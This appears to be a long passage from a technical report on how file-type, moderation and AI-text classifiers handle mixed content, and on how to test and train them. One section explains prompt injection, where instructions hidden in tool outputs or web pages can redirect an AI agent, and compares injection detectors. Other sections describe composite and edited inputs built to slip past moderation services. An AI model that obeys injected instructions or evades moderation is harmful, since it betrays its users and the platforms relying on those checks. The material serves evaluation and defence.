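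All three models date from 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so newer models may miss less. The inputs were also random lists of sentences, and connected text could be easier or harder.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found a similar effect in guardrails, the classifiers that screen users' questions to a chatbot and its answers. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles to a question made guardrails more likely to classify the input as safe. This reduced false alarms but also made them miss harmful questions. The paper suggests that guardrails may associate informative text with safety or default to "safe" when the input is more complex.

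### Combining scores from chunks

A program can also divide a long document into chunks, score each one and combine the scores. Suppose a document has 20 chunks, of which one scores 0.95 for harmful content and the other nineteen score 0.02. The mean is

$$\frac{0.95 + 19 \times 0.02}{20} \approx 0.067$$

and the maximum is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum flags the document and the mean doesn't. The mean would reach 0.5 only if at least 11 of the chunks scored 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 would catch this document, but it would also flag a harmless one in which every chunk scored 0.07.

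The maximum causes more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance for an error. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-chunk documents that it flags is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If one flagged chunk is enough to flag a document, and errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks would flag about 63% of harmless 100-chunk documents. To flag only 1% of harmless 20-chunk documents, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per chunk. That would require a higher threshold, which would make it miss more harmful chunks.

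False alarms within one document probably aren't independent. A manual full of commands might trigger several and a novel none, in which case fewer documents are flagged than if the errors were independent. If each document has 20 chunks and each chunk has a 1% false alarm rate, between 1% and 20% of harmless documents will be flagged, however the errors are related.

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a security classifier that takes the maximum score across an input's chunks and applies the same threshold to inputs of any length. But every prompt in its evaluation fit in a single chunk, so the results don't show how many false alarms this rule causes on longer inputs.

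*FLARE* (2026) directly compares the mean and the maximum in a related task, repairing faulty programs. It scores small units of a program for how suspicious they look, combines the scores for each line and passes the combined scores to a language model that repairs the code. The model solved 59.4% of the problems in one benchmark and 62.5% in another with the mean, compared with 65.1% and 69.7% with the maximum. The maximum may not be the better choice for moderation, however, because blocking a legitimate document does more harm than wrongly suspecting a line of code.

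### Instructions embedded in documents and web pages

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or an email account. The text a tool returns may contain a stranger's instructions, and the agent might follow those instead of its user's. Researchers call this prompt injection. One defence is a small classifier that checks each tool output before the agent reads it.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such detectors. Their input windows hold between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and most ignore any text beyond that. A detector with a 512-token window would read about 5% of a 10,000-token web page. Meta's Prompt Guard instead splits long inputs into 512-token segments, and Liu used the highest segment score. The same page would make 20 segments, as in the example above.

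Liu collected harmless outputs for testing by running the correct sequences of tool calls from two simulated environments. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and Slack, gave 339 outputs, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline, gave 1,533. Liu then inserted published attacks into these outputs to make injected versions, and also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with embedded instructions.

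The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm rates use the default thresholds. The detection rates use thresholds that Liu set separately on each test to give 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
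| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Across all fifteen detectors, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. One flagged output is enough to interrupt a task, so PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's tasks. If errors were independent and every task had the average 3.5 outputs, about 70% would have been stopped. The difference suggests that false alarms cluster in the same tasks, although variation in task length would also lower the figure.

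Some false alarms come from the mixture of formats. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README excerpts, many of them full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs reduced PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%. Even without the field names, PIGuard detected only 3.0% of the injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, so cleaning up the format didn't make it useful on AgentDojo.

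A simpler explanation for PIGuard's high score on BIPIA is that its published training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, as Liu found. The same data included 53 of the 62 attacks used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected those 53 in 52.1% of cases and the nine it hadn't seen in 55.8%. Nine attacks are a small sample, but training on the embedded text gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the host was unfamiliar.

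Liu's tool outputs come from simulations. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mostly used injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy and made a copy of each page without the injection, so a detector can't do well by recognising the topics or layouts that attackers favour. The test set has 9,175 pairs of pages. The detection rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy on the HTML versions.

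| Detector | Injections detected | False alarms on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a far smaller model, on 29,500 other pairs from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. Its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it read the clean pages as Markdown.

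The detection rates probably overstate how well the classifiers would work in everyday use. The researchers kept a page only if at least four of six votes by three language models identified an injection, so the test leaves out attacks that most such models miss. Half of the test pages contain an attack. If only one page in 1,000 did, about 7% of the pages BrowseSafe-Guard flagged would contain one, even with the error rates it had on HTML.

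Training on difficult harmless examples may not solve false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that such training nearly eliminated false alarms on a curated set of harmless inputs but left them largely in place on inputs from outside sources.

### Quotations and technical instructions

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a combination of defences that raised false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents. Most of these documents contained text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. A README can also contain a real instruction to run a command, but that instruction is meant for a person who has chosen to install the software, and a detector can only infer this from the surrounding text.

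Hate-speech classifiers make a similar mistake with quotations. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes between using a phrase and mentioning it. A person who quotes an insult to object to it is only mentioning it, but a classifier may flag the post as hateful. Platforms that rely on such classifiers can therefore remove posts that argue against hatred, even though several platforms recognise the value of these posts in their policies.

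The correct label for a plain-text tutorial that quotes a web page depends on the program that opens the file. But a classifier needs the rest of the document to determine whether an author endorses a quoted insult.

Neither the mean nor the maximum can use that information. Suppose the chunk that scored 0.95 quotes a threat and the other nineteen condemn it. The maximum is still 0.95 and the mean is still 0.067, the same as for a document that makes the threat and then changes the subject. A system could instead run a second classifier on the whole document when a chunk scores high. But the guardrail results show that this is risky too, because harmless text can push a classifier towards "safe" even when it doesn't excuse the harmful part.

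### Images and text that are harmless separately

Scoring each part separately also fails when the harm comes from the combination. The caption "You'd fit right in here" is an insult on a photograph of a pigsty, though the caption and the photograph are each harmless alone. The same caption on a photograph of a party would be friendly.

Facebook AI built a contest around such cases. According to *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), the organisers matched hateful memes with harmless ones that had either the same caption on a different picture or a different caption on the same picture. A classifier that reads only the caption must give the same answer to both memes in a same-caption pair, so it gets one of them wrong. The dataset had over 10,000 memes. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes a prize-winning entry, reports that the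 state of the art was 64.73% accurate, well below human performance.

Some later tests were easier to pass without looking at the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) found that models could learn to handle several image-and-text safety tests from the text alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a similar result on MOSSBench, which pairs the same photographs with harmless and harmful requests. A simple classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in 96% to 98% of comparisons, even when a blank grey image replaced the photograph.

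*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of combining images and text more directly. For each of 8,187 image-text pairs, human annotators rated the image, the text and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. One example combines a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like".

The five models in the study were about 90% accurate when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when the image and text were each safe and the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when given each one separately.

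The models also made the opposite mistake by often labeling the whole pair unsafe if either part looked unsafe, even when someone was asking an educational question about a historical event. Taking the maximum of two separate scores would cause the same two kinds of error.

When choosing between safe and unsafe, the best of 17 models had an F1 score of 74.6%, compared with 91% for people. One of the models scored 99.8% on *MSTS* (2025), an earlier set of 400 image-and-text prompts, but all of those prompts are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%.

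Images that are harmless individually can also form a harmful message together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 287 harmful sets of such images and 287 harmless sets.

| System | Harmful sets detected | Harmless sets correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| Four commercial moderation services | 10–30% | 83–97% |
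| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Claude had a high detection rate, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless sets. MiShield balanced detection and false alarms better, but Lv and colleagues trained it on examples from the same dataset.

The commercial services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set of images into a single picture. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell from 75.6% to 58.5% when it was given the joined pictures. Joining the images therefore probably explains part of the services' poor results, though a drop of that size would not account for the whole gap.

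### Texts written partly by AI

If a student writes an essay and a chatbot rewrites two paragraphs, a detector that must label the essay "human" or "AI" has no obviously correct choice. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) introduced MixSet, the first dataset of such mixed texts, and found that existing detectors had difficulty with them. MixSet was small, and researchers have since built larger datasets with more detailed labels.

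*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) distinguishes between labelling the whole document, labelling each sentence and locating the boundaries between human and AI passages. This resembles the choice between labelling a whole file and labelling spans within it. The paper also describes definitions that count an AI-written sentence only if it breaks a policy. For example, a teacher might allow AI translation but not AI-written arguments.

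Datasets differ in how they label text that mixes human and AI writing. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) bases its document labels on whether a text contains any AI-edited content, so an essay with one edited sentence gets the same label as an essay edited throughout. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) labels individual sentences, but it counts a sentence as machine-generated if any part of it is, so a sentence with that label can still contain human writing.

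A percentage is still ambiguous. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks what a detector's report of "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. An essay with one AI-written paragraph might deserve a high number under the second meaning and a low one under the third.

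Combining several detectors raises the same difficulty as combining chunks. Schnell cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, all written without AI. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays (98%), so a teacher who treated any single flag as proof would have accused almost every student. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays (20%).

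Detectors that label smaller pieces can miss nearly all the AI text and still look accurate. *HACo-Det* (2025) tested how well detectors label individual words in co-written texts of a kind absent from their training data. In news articles where AI had written about 20% of the words, a detector called SeqXGPT found 0.7% of those words. Because it labelled almost everything human, it still labelled roughly 80% of all words correctly. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, found 71% of the AI-written words, and 74% of the words it flagged were AI-written.

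Neighbouring sentences can help when one sentence gives too little evidence. *SenFlow* (2026) presents a dataset of 16,000 mixed documents from news and biomedicine, and a detector that uses neighbouring sentences. It argues that AI-written sentences tend to form continuous blocks, so an ambiguous sentence surrounded by AI text is more likely to be AI-written. That clue would be weaker in an essay where a chatbot had changed isolated sentences.

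## How are failures on mixed files found and measured?

To find these failures, developers can review a classifier's errors by type, collect files on which different tools disagree, build mixed files from known parts, or edit a file and check whether the classifier labels the new version correctly. The first two methods use real files but can't easily show that mixed content caused an error. The last two can isolate the cause but use artificial files, so a good test also needs real mixed files labelled by people.

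### Reading errors type by type

Low scores on particular types, such as .txt files in the test by Nandan and colleagues, show which types to investigate first. Unlike an F1 score, a confusion matrix also shows which wrong labels the files received. It counts how often the classifier gave each label to files of each true type. If the classifier labelled most of the misclassified web pages JavaScript, embedded scripts are a likely cause. If it labelled most of them XML, HTML's similarity to XML is a better explanation.

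Someone then has to open the misclassified files and read them. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect AI-written code. The team looked through the samples and found that some contained a lot of ordinary prose, mixed with the code or in place of it, so they trained a small classifier to label each line as code or text. A similar tool could estimate how much of each misclassified file is in a second format. However, the team trained theirs on Stack Overflow snippets and Twitch chat messages, so it might not work well on a README.

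Reading only the errors can be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 misclassified web pages contain long scripts. If 60 of 100 correctly classified pages do too, the scripts don't explain the errors. If only 20 do, and the classifier gets 5% of all pages wrong, its error rate on pages with long scripts is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 13.6\%$$

compared with about 2.6% on the other pages. Even that difference isn't proof, because pages with long scripts may be unusual in other ways.

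### Files on which tools disagree

Running two classifiers on the same unlabelled files and comparing their answers is a cheap way to find difficult cases. In edeca's *Testing Magika*, David Cannings describes doing this in 2024 with 124,791 attachments from a spam trap. The file command identified about 98% of them as PDFs, which left roughly 2,000 others. The disagreements went both ways:

- Magika identified 65 RTF documents and the file command only 40. One that the command missed had a damaged header, but Microsoft's software would still open it.
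- Magika recognised three Java archives, of which the file command recognised one.
- The file command correctly identified an ACE archive that Magika labelled as Flash.
- One file consisted of a single HTML tag that redirects a browser. The file command labelled it plain text and Magika labelled it a Windows internet shortcut. Cannings considered neither label correct, but neither badly wrong.

Some other disagreements were between text, HTML and JavaScript. These are the most likely to involve mixed files, but Cannings doesn't count them.

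Before comparing tools, a tester has to match up the names they use for each file type. Fratantonio and colleagues found that versions 5.41 and 5.44 of the file command give Windows programs different MIME types. Comparing the two versions' output directly would therefore count every Windows program as a disagreement.

The method also misses errors that the tools share. Cannings found two PDFs whose header wasn't at the start of the file, and neither tool recognised them. Suppose two tools each mislabel 100 of 1,000 files. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 files, so comparing the tools can reveal about 90 of the first tool's errors. If they give the same wrong answer on 80 files, the comparison reveals only 20.

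Tools that use the same signatures are especially likely to share errors. Kumaravel, Dearborn and colleagues compared DROID, FIDO and Siegfried on about 16,000 files in *Measuring the Accuracy of File Format Identification Tools*, and the tools agreed on 89.65% of them. According to a post from the Open Planets Foundation, such tools implement the same signatures, from a format registry called PRONOM. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

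Comparing the outputs of single-label tools is also an unreliable way to find failures on mixed files. Two tools can agree that a README is Markdown when both have omitted its shell commands. They can also disagree about a web page that contains both HTML and JavaScript, because one reports HTML and the other reports JavaScript.

With more tools, a tester can rank the files. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) compares groups of parsers, programs that read a format's structure, and scores each file by how many pairs of groups disagree about it. Clean files and badly broken ones typically score low because the parsers agree about them, while files with subtler problems score higher. Ranking files in a similar way by their classifier outputs could help people decide which to inspect first.

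Disagreement between tools isn't a measure of accuracy, because it doesn't show which tool is right. Bitsgalore's *Evaluation of identification tools* (2011) describes tests of several tools against 22 criteria. The evaluation couldn't measure accuracy adequately, because that would have required a collection of files whose formats were already known.

### Building files from known parts

Testers solve this problem through controlled composition, in which they insert a known donor file, or part of one, into a known host. They then know both file types, the share of each and the exact boundaries. Koch and colleagues built their polyglots this way. Their paper also describes mitra, an existing tool that can append, nest or interleave two files, using comments or padding to hold the extra content.

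*Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to test moderation software. Its tool, DUO, took short harmful sentences that a service's text filter already flagged, replaced parts of each with a picture or speech, and combined the pieces into an image or video. The services missed most of these composites, and in the worst case all of them. On a separate set of 150 ordinary harmful images, the services detected 97.8% on average.

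The team asked 40 people to rate 240 composites on a five-point scale, and the scores averaged about 4.2 for harmfulness and 4.1 for realism. A few composites seemed harmless despite the label their construction gave them, for instance because an image search had returned a charming cartoon. In a smaller test, moving the picture and text from the left of the screen to the right let 3.2% of the videos get past moderation.

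For files, the main risk is that the classifier reacts to how the inserted text joins the host file, not to the mix of formats. A careless insertion may split a line or put code where no author would write it. A control file, with text of the host's own type and the same length inserted in the same place, can separate this effect from the effect of mixing. If the classifier also mislabels the control, the second format isn't needed to explain the error.

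### Edits that should or shouldn't change the label

Metamorphic testing compares a classifier's answers before and after an edit. For example, the file command recognised a JavaScript snippet only when it had no spaces around an equals sign. Removing the spaces didn't change the language, so a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct label.

The rule that links the two answers is a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives simple examples for language tasks. Paraphrasing a text shouldn't change the output, while swapping two people in a one-way relationship should reverse the relation that the model reports. For mixed files, the same edit can require different results for the host label and for the set of types:

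| Edit | Host label should | Set of types should |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable in a Python file | stay the same | stay the same |
| Add shell commands to a README | stay the same | gain shell |
| Remove the only script from a web page | stay the same | lose JavaScript |
| Save a README's Python example as a separate file | become Python | lose Markdown |

Published tests of moderation software have found many failures. In *MTTM*, a study of text moderation, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), a group that included much of the later DUO team, examined 2,000 real messages and derived eleven kinds of edit that leave a harmful message recognisable to people. Two commercial services each missed more than four in five edited messages in their worst category, and a third service missed about half in its worst. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) reports average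 error rates from about one in six to one in two across five commercial services. Both studies were designed to find content that gets past moderation, so these rates don't show how often the services fail on ordinary posts.

A broken relation can also be a false alarm. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations. The models broke the relation in 18% of the tests. The researchers checked 967 of those cases by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

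*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) separately counts edits that change the prediction and those that also pass a check on their meaning. One of its test collections consists of GitHub issues, which mix prose with code, web addresses and error output. File formats allow stricter checks than prose does. For instance, a parser can confirm that a Python file is still valid after a tester renames a variable.

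A classifier can also pass these tests while being consistently wrong. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the relation held even though the original answer was incorrect. A classifier that labelled every file "text" would pass every test in which the label should stay the same. Testers therefore also need edits that should change the label, and some files whose correct labels they know.

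### Designing a test set

Controlled composition makes it possible to run the graded test that is missing for file-type classifiers. The test should vary the host type, the embedded type, the embedded part's share of the file and its position. Ten types give 90 ordered pairs, because JavaScript inside HTML and HTML inside JavaScript are different cases. With five shares (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) and three positions (start, middle and end), the number of cells is

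$$90 \times 5 \times 3 = 1{,}350$$

At 30 files per cell, the test set has 40,500 files.

All the test files should be about the same length, say 20,000 bytes, with the embedded part ranging from 200 bytes (1%) to 10,000 bytes (50%). If the tester instead kept the embedded part at 200 bytes and changed the length of the host, a file that was 50% embedded content would be only 400 bytes long. Accuracy might then change because of file length rather than the share of embedded content.

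Running the newer Magika model checks the test itself, because the model reads only the beginning and end of a file. If the embedded part is in the middle and the host's beginning and end don't change, Magika should give the same label at all five shares.

Some cells may be impossible to build. A PNG image, for example, has to start with its eight fixed bytes, so "start" must mean the first place where the host allows other content. The tester should also embed content the way the host normally holds it, such as in script tags for JavaScript in HTML or in a quoted string for SQL in Python. If a pair has no plausible arrangement, it is better to drop it and report the omission. The controls, which insert text of the host's own type, add 150 cells, or 4,500 files.

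### How precise are the results?

Thirty files per cell give only a rough estimate. If a classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ files right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 27 correct answers out of 30, the interval is about 74% to 97%. Pooling the 15 cells for one pair gives 450 files, and at 90% correct the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. The full set is therefore better for comparing pairs, shares or positions than for judging single cells.

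With so many cells, some will look bad by chance. If the true accuracy were 90% in every cell, about 35 of the 1,350 would still have at least seven errors in 30 files. The tester should rerun the worst cells with new files before trying to explain them.

The intervals also assume that the files are independent, which isn't true if they share donors. If each type had 30 donors, and each donor were used once as host and once as embedded part wherever its type appears, every donor would occur in 270 of the 40,500 files. One unusual donor could affect many cells. Bommarito had a similar problem with disk blocks from the same files, so he calculated his interval by repeatedly resampling whole files instead of blocks. Treating the blocks as independent would have narrowed the interval from 22–32% to about 24–29%.

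### Testing fewer combinations

Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, requires every pair of values from different factors to occur together at least once, so each host must occur with each embedded type, share and position. The 90 ordered pairs of host and embedded type need at least 90 configurations, and 90 are enough if the tester rotates the shares and positions across them.

| Design | Configurations | Files, at 30 each |
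|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,350 | 40,500 |
| Every combination of any three factors | 450 | 13,500 |
| Every combination of any two factors | 90 | 2,700 |

The pairwise design needs 93% fewer files, but it tests each pair of types at only one share and one position. Suppose a classifier mislabels a web page only when JavaScript makes up 50% of it and comes at the start. If the tester assigns the settings at random, the chance of including that case is 1 in 15 with the pairwise design and 1 in 3 with the three-factor design.

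The pairwise design also can't show how accuracy on one pair changes with the share, though it is suitable for a quick check after each change to a classifier. To find out how much JavaScript it takes to change Magika's label from HTML, a tester needs to test that pair at all five shares, and preferably at more shares around the point where the label changes.

### Why real mixed files are also needed

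A high score on composites may only show that the classifier handles composites made the way one program makes them. The early version of pico-type that did well on artificial text but poorly on Wikipedia also identified the language of real source code only 3.0% of the time. Kishore reports perfect scores for some of its other outputs on 500 artificial samples, with a 95% interval of 99.2% to 100%. That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between artificial and real files.

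A companion set of naturally mixed files can come from public collections. Forensics Wiki's *File format identification* recommends Govdocs1, a million files that researchers may redistribute. The Apache Tika project, whose software detects file types and extracts text, takes test files from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl records the type Tika detected for each file, which makes particular formats easy to find. But selecting files this way leaves out those that Tika mislabelled.

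The companion set should include a random sample to show how common each mixture is. Testers can add files on which tools disagree, but should report those results separately because difficult files are overrepresented in that group. Even a complete set of a rare type may be small. If a detector found all 30 of the real polyglots that Koch and colleagues collected, we could be 95% confident only that it would find more than about 90% of similar files.

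### How should people settle disputed labels?

At least two people should label each file independently, without seeing any classifier's answer. They need written rules for common questions, such as whether commented-out code counts and how short an embedded part can be and still count. If they mark the start, end and type of every part and name the host, testers can derive the other labels from their work.

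For the *MTTM* study, Wang and colleagues trained three annotators, gave them test tasks and used the majority label. A vote works well when someone has missed something, but less well when two answers are defensible, as with a web page that is mostly script, because it hides the reason for the dispute. A third person should compare the disputed file with the written rules and record the reason for the decision. If the rules don't settle the case, the team should add a rule and recheck similar files. If both labels remain reasonable, as for a header file that is valid C and C++, the test should accept either.

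Annotators who use parsers to check whether a file is valid in some format should try several, because a single parser can reject a valid file or accept an invalid one (*Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers*, 2020).

The team should also report how often the annotators agreed before settling disputes. Raw agreement can look high simply because most files aren't mixed. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 files as mixed and agree on 90 files overall. By chance alone, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed chance:

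$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.44 is only moderate, but the value depends on the formula. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guesses would be spread equally across the options, would give 0.80 for the same two annotators. The DUO study's reported values of 0.84 and 0.81 also use Randolph's kappa.

### Choosing the metric

The right metric depends on which true label the user needs:

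| Use | True label | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program to open the file | host type | host accuracy |
| Choosing which scanners to run | set of types | recall of embedded types, exact match |
| Extracting or skipping the code | labelled spans | overlap of spans |

Suppose a web page contains JavaScript and CSS, and a classifier reports only HTML and JavaScript. It has identified the host and one of the two embedded types, so its recall of embedded types is 50%. It fails exact match, which requires the complete set with nothing extra. This answer scores the same under exact match as a completely wrong one, so it is best to report both metrics.

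A classifier could get perfect recall by reporting every type for every file. The results therefore need to include how often it reports a second type in ordinary files, especially if the mixture is rare in everyday use.

A classifier that returns a single label can never match both types in a composite file, so the tester can record whether it reported the host type, the embedded type, a generic label or some other type. For an HTML file with an embedded script, this would show whether Magika's label changes directly from HTML to JavaScript as the script grows or becomes TXT in between.

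For spans, the usual measure of overlap is intersection over union: the number of bytes that both the true and predicted spans cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. If the true code occupies bytes 1,000 to 1,499 and the classifier marks bytes 1,200 to 1,799, the result is

$$\frac{300}{500 + 600 - 300} = 37.5\%$$

The classifier found 60% of the code, but half of what it marked as code was not code. Overall byte accuracy would hide such errors when the embedded part is small. If that part made up 1% of the bytes, a classifier that labelled every byte as the host format would be 99% accurate.

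### Results by share and position

A single average can hide a sharp drop in accuracy. If one classifier is 80% accurate at all five shares and another scores 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 20%, both average 80%. The second is better on files with small embedded parts but wrong on most files that are half and half. *Droid* (2025) found a related pattern in detectors of AI-written code. On files that combined human and AI code, scores tended to fall as the share of human code rose, with a correlation of −0.43.

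Results for each share and position of the embedded part also help identify the cause of failures. If recall of embedded types is low only in the middle of files, the input window may be the cause. If recall is low at every position when the part makes up 1% of the file but improves with larger parts, the classifier may need more evidence than a small part provides.

Anyone who changes a classifier to improve these results must also check that accuracy on ordinary files hasn't fallen. Both 2023 moderation studies report this check, run on the original test sets after retraining. The old and new versions should run on the same files, because counting the changed answers can detect smaller losses than comparing two averages. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 ordinary files falls from 99.0% to 98.8%. If the two scores came from separate samples of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance.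 But if the new version gets 50 files wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 30 of the old one's errors, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

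## How can training data be built to cover mixed files?

Developers can label real mixed files more fully, or they can build composites, which are artificial mixed files made from donor files. Either way, they must decide which label to train on and how many mixed files to add. For composites, they must also decide which files to combine and how to join them. The label matters most, because a classifier trained to give one answer per file won't learn to report two, however many mixed files are in its training data. There is much less evidence about the other choices. Magika's developers trained on composites but measured the effect only on files with one label each.

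### Which label to train on

A training sample whose bytes are 70% HTML and 30% JavaScript could have a host label (HTML), a soft label (0.7 for HTML and 0.3 for JavaScript), or two independent yes-or-no labels, both "yes".

Host labels and soft labels both work with cross-entropy loss. If $y_i$ is the label's value for type $i$ and $p_i$ is the softmax probability, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i y_i \ln p_i$$

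With a host label, $y$ is 1 for HTML and 0 for everything else, so the loss is just $-\ln p_{\text{HTML}}$. Yes-or-no labels need binary cross-entropy, which scores each sigmoid output $q_i$ separately:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i) \right]$$

The table shows the loss for three possible outputs, assuming the classifier gives every other type a score close to zero. Softmax can't produce the last one, because its probabilities add up to 1.

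| Output for HTML and JavaScript | Host label | Soft label | Yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | – | – | 0.02 |

When the file is labeled with its host format, the classifier minimizes its loss by ignoring the JavaScript. This is fine for a program that only has to open the file. Google's *Model card* (2024) for the first release of Magika lists as a resulting limitation that the model outputs a single type, so it can't assign two types to a polyglot.

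With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives HTML exactly 0.7 and JavaScript 0.3. But a score of 0.7 could mean that 70% of the bytes are HTML or that the whole file is probably HTML, and a user can't tell which. Even with these ideal scores, Magika would return the generic label TXT unless JavaScript's threshold were below 0.3, because HTML needs a probability of about 0.80.

Soft labels work worst for small parts of a file. Suppose a 5,000-byte README contains one 50-byte shell command, so its soft label for shell is 0.01. If the classifier outputs 0.001 instead, the loss rises by only about 0.014, so training does little to correct the error. With a yes-or-no label, the loss for the same output would be 6.9.

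Yes-or-no labels therefore suit a scanner best, but they don't identify the host. A classifier can learn both if it has a softmax output for the host and sigmoid outputs for the types present, and is trained to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Kishore trains pico-type on a weighted sum of seven losses, with weights from 1.0 to 3.0.

### Labels that are missing or can't be learned

Most existing files have only a host label, and treating every other type as absent would be a mistake. Suppose the training data has 1,000 web pages with scripts, labelled only as HTML, and 100 similar composites labelled as both HTML and JavaScript. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, its loss is lowest when it gives all of them a JavaScript score of 100/1,100, or about 9%, so the composites would have almost no effect.

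The remedy for unknown labels is to leave them out of the loss. pico-type already does this for outputs that don't apply, such as the human language of a binary file. A developer could do the same for individual types, so that a page labelled only as HTML would train the HTML output but not the JavaScript output.

Parsers can fill in many of the missing labels by recording where each part starts and ends in real HTML and Markdown files. Magika's 2024 training set had up to a million files per type, so its HTML files alone could supply many natural mixtures. Parsers will miss some content, such as a command in a README that the author didn't mark as code, so types they don't find should sometimes be labeled unknown instead of absent.

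The label also has to match the bytes that the classifier reads. The newer Magika model's windows would include part of a 4,000-byte script in a 100,000-byte page at only about 2% of the script's possible positions. If every such page were labeled "JavaScript present", about 98% of the labels would refer to code outside the windows, and the model could reduce its loss only by predicting JavaScript for any large web page. A developer should therefore extract the windows before labeling them, which is easy if the label records where each part starts and ends. The host label doesn't have this problem, because it describes the whole file.

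### Which files to combine

A classifier with 200 file types has 39,800 ordered pairs of host and embedded type. At 1,000 composite files per pair, the training set would need nearly 40 million files, many of them combinations that nobody would ever produce, so the developer has to choose which pairs to include.

Koch and colleagues chose which formats to pair by looking at real attacks. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they searched security reports for polyglots and noted the formats and how the attackers had joined them. HTA, a format for Windows programs written in HTML, was combined with a dozen other formats, partly because the program that runs it skips any data it can't parse. They left out two kinds of join, interleaving and hiding a file in padding, because few of the formats they tested allow either.

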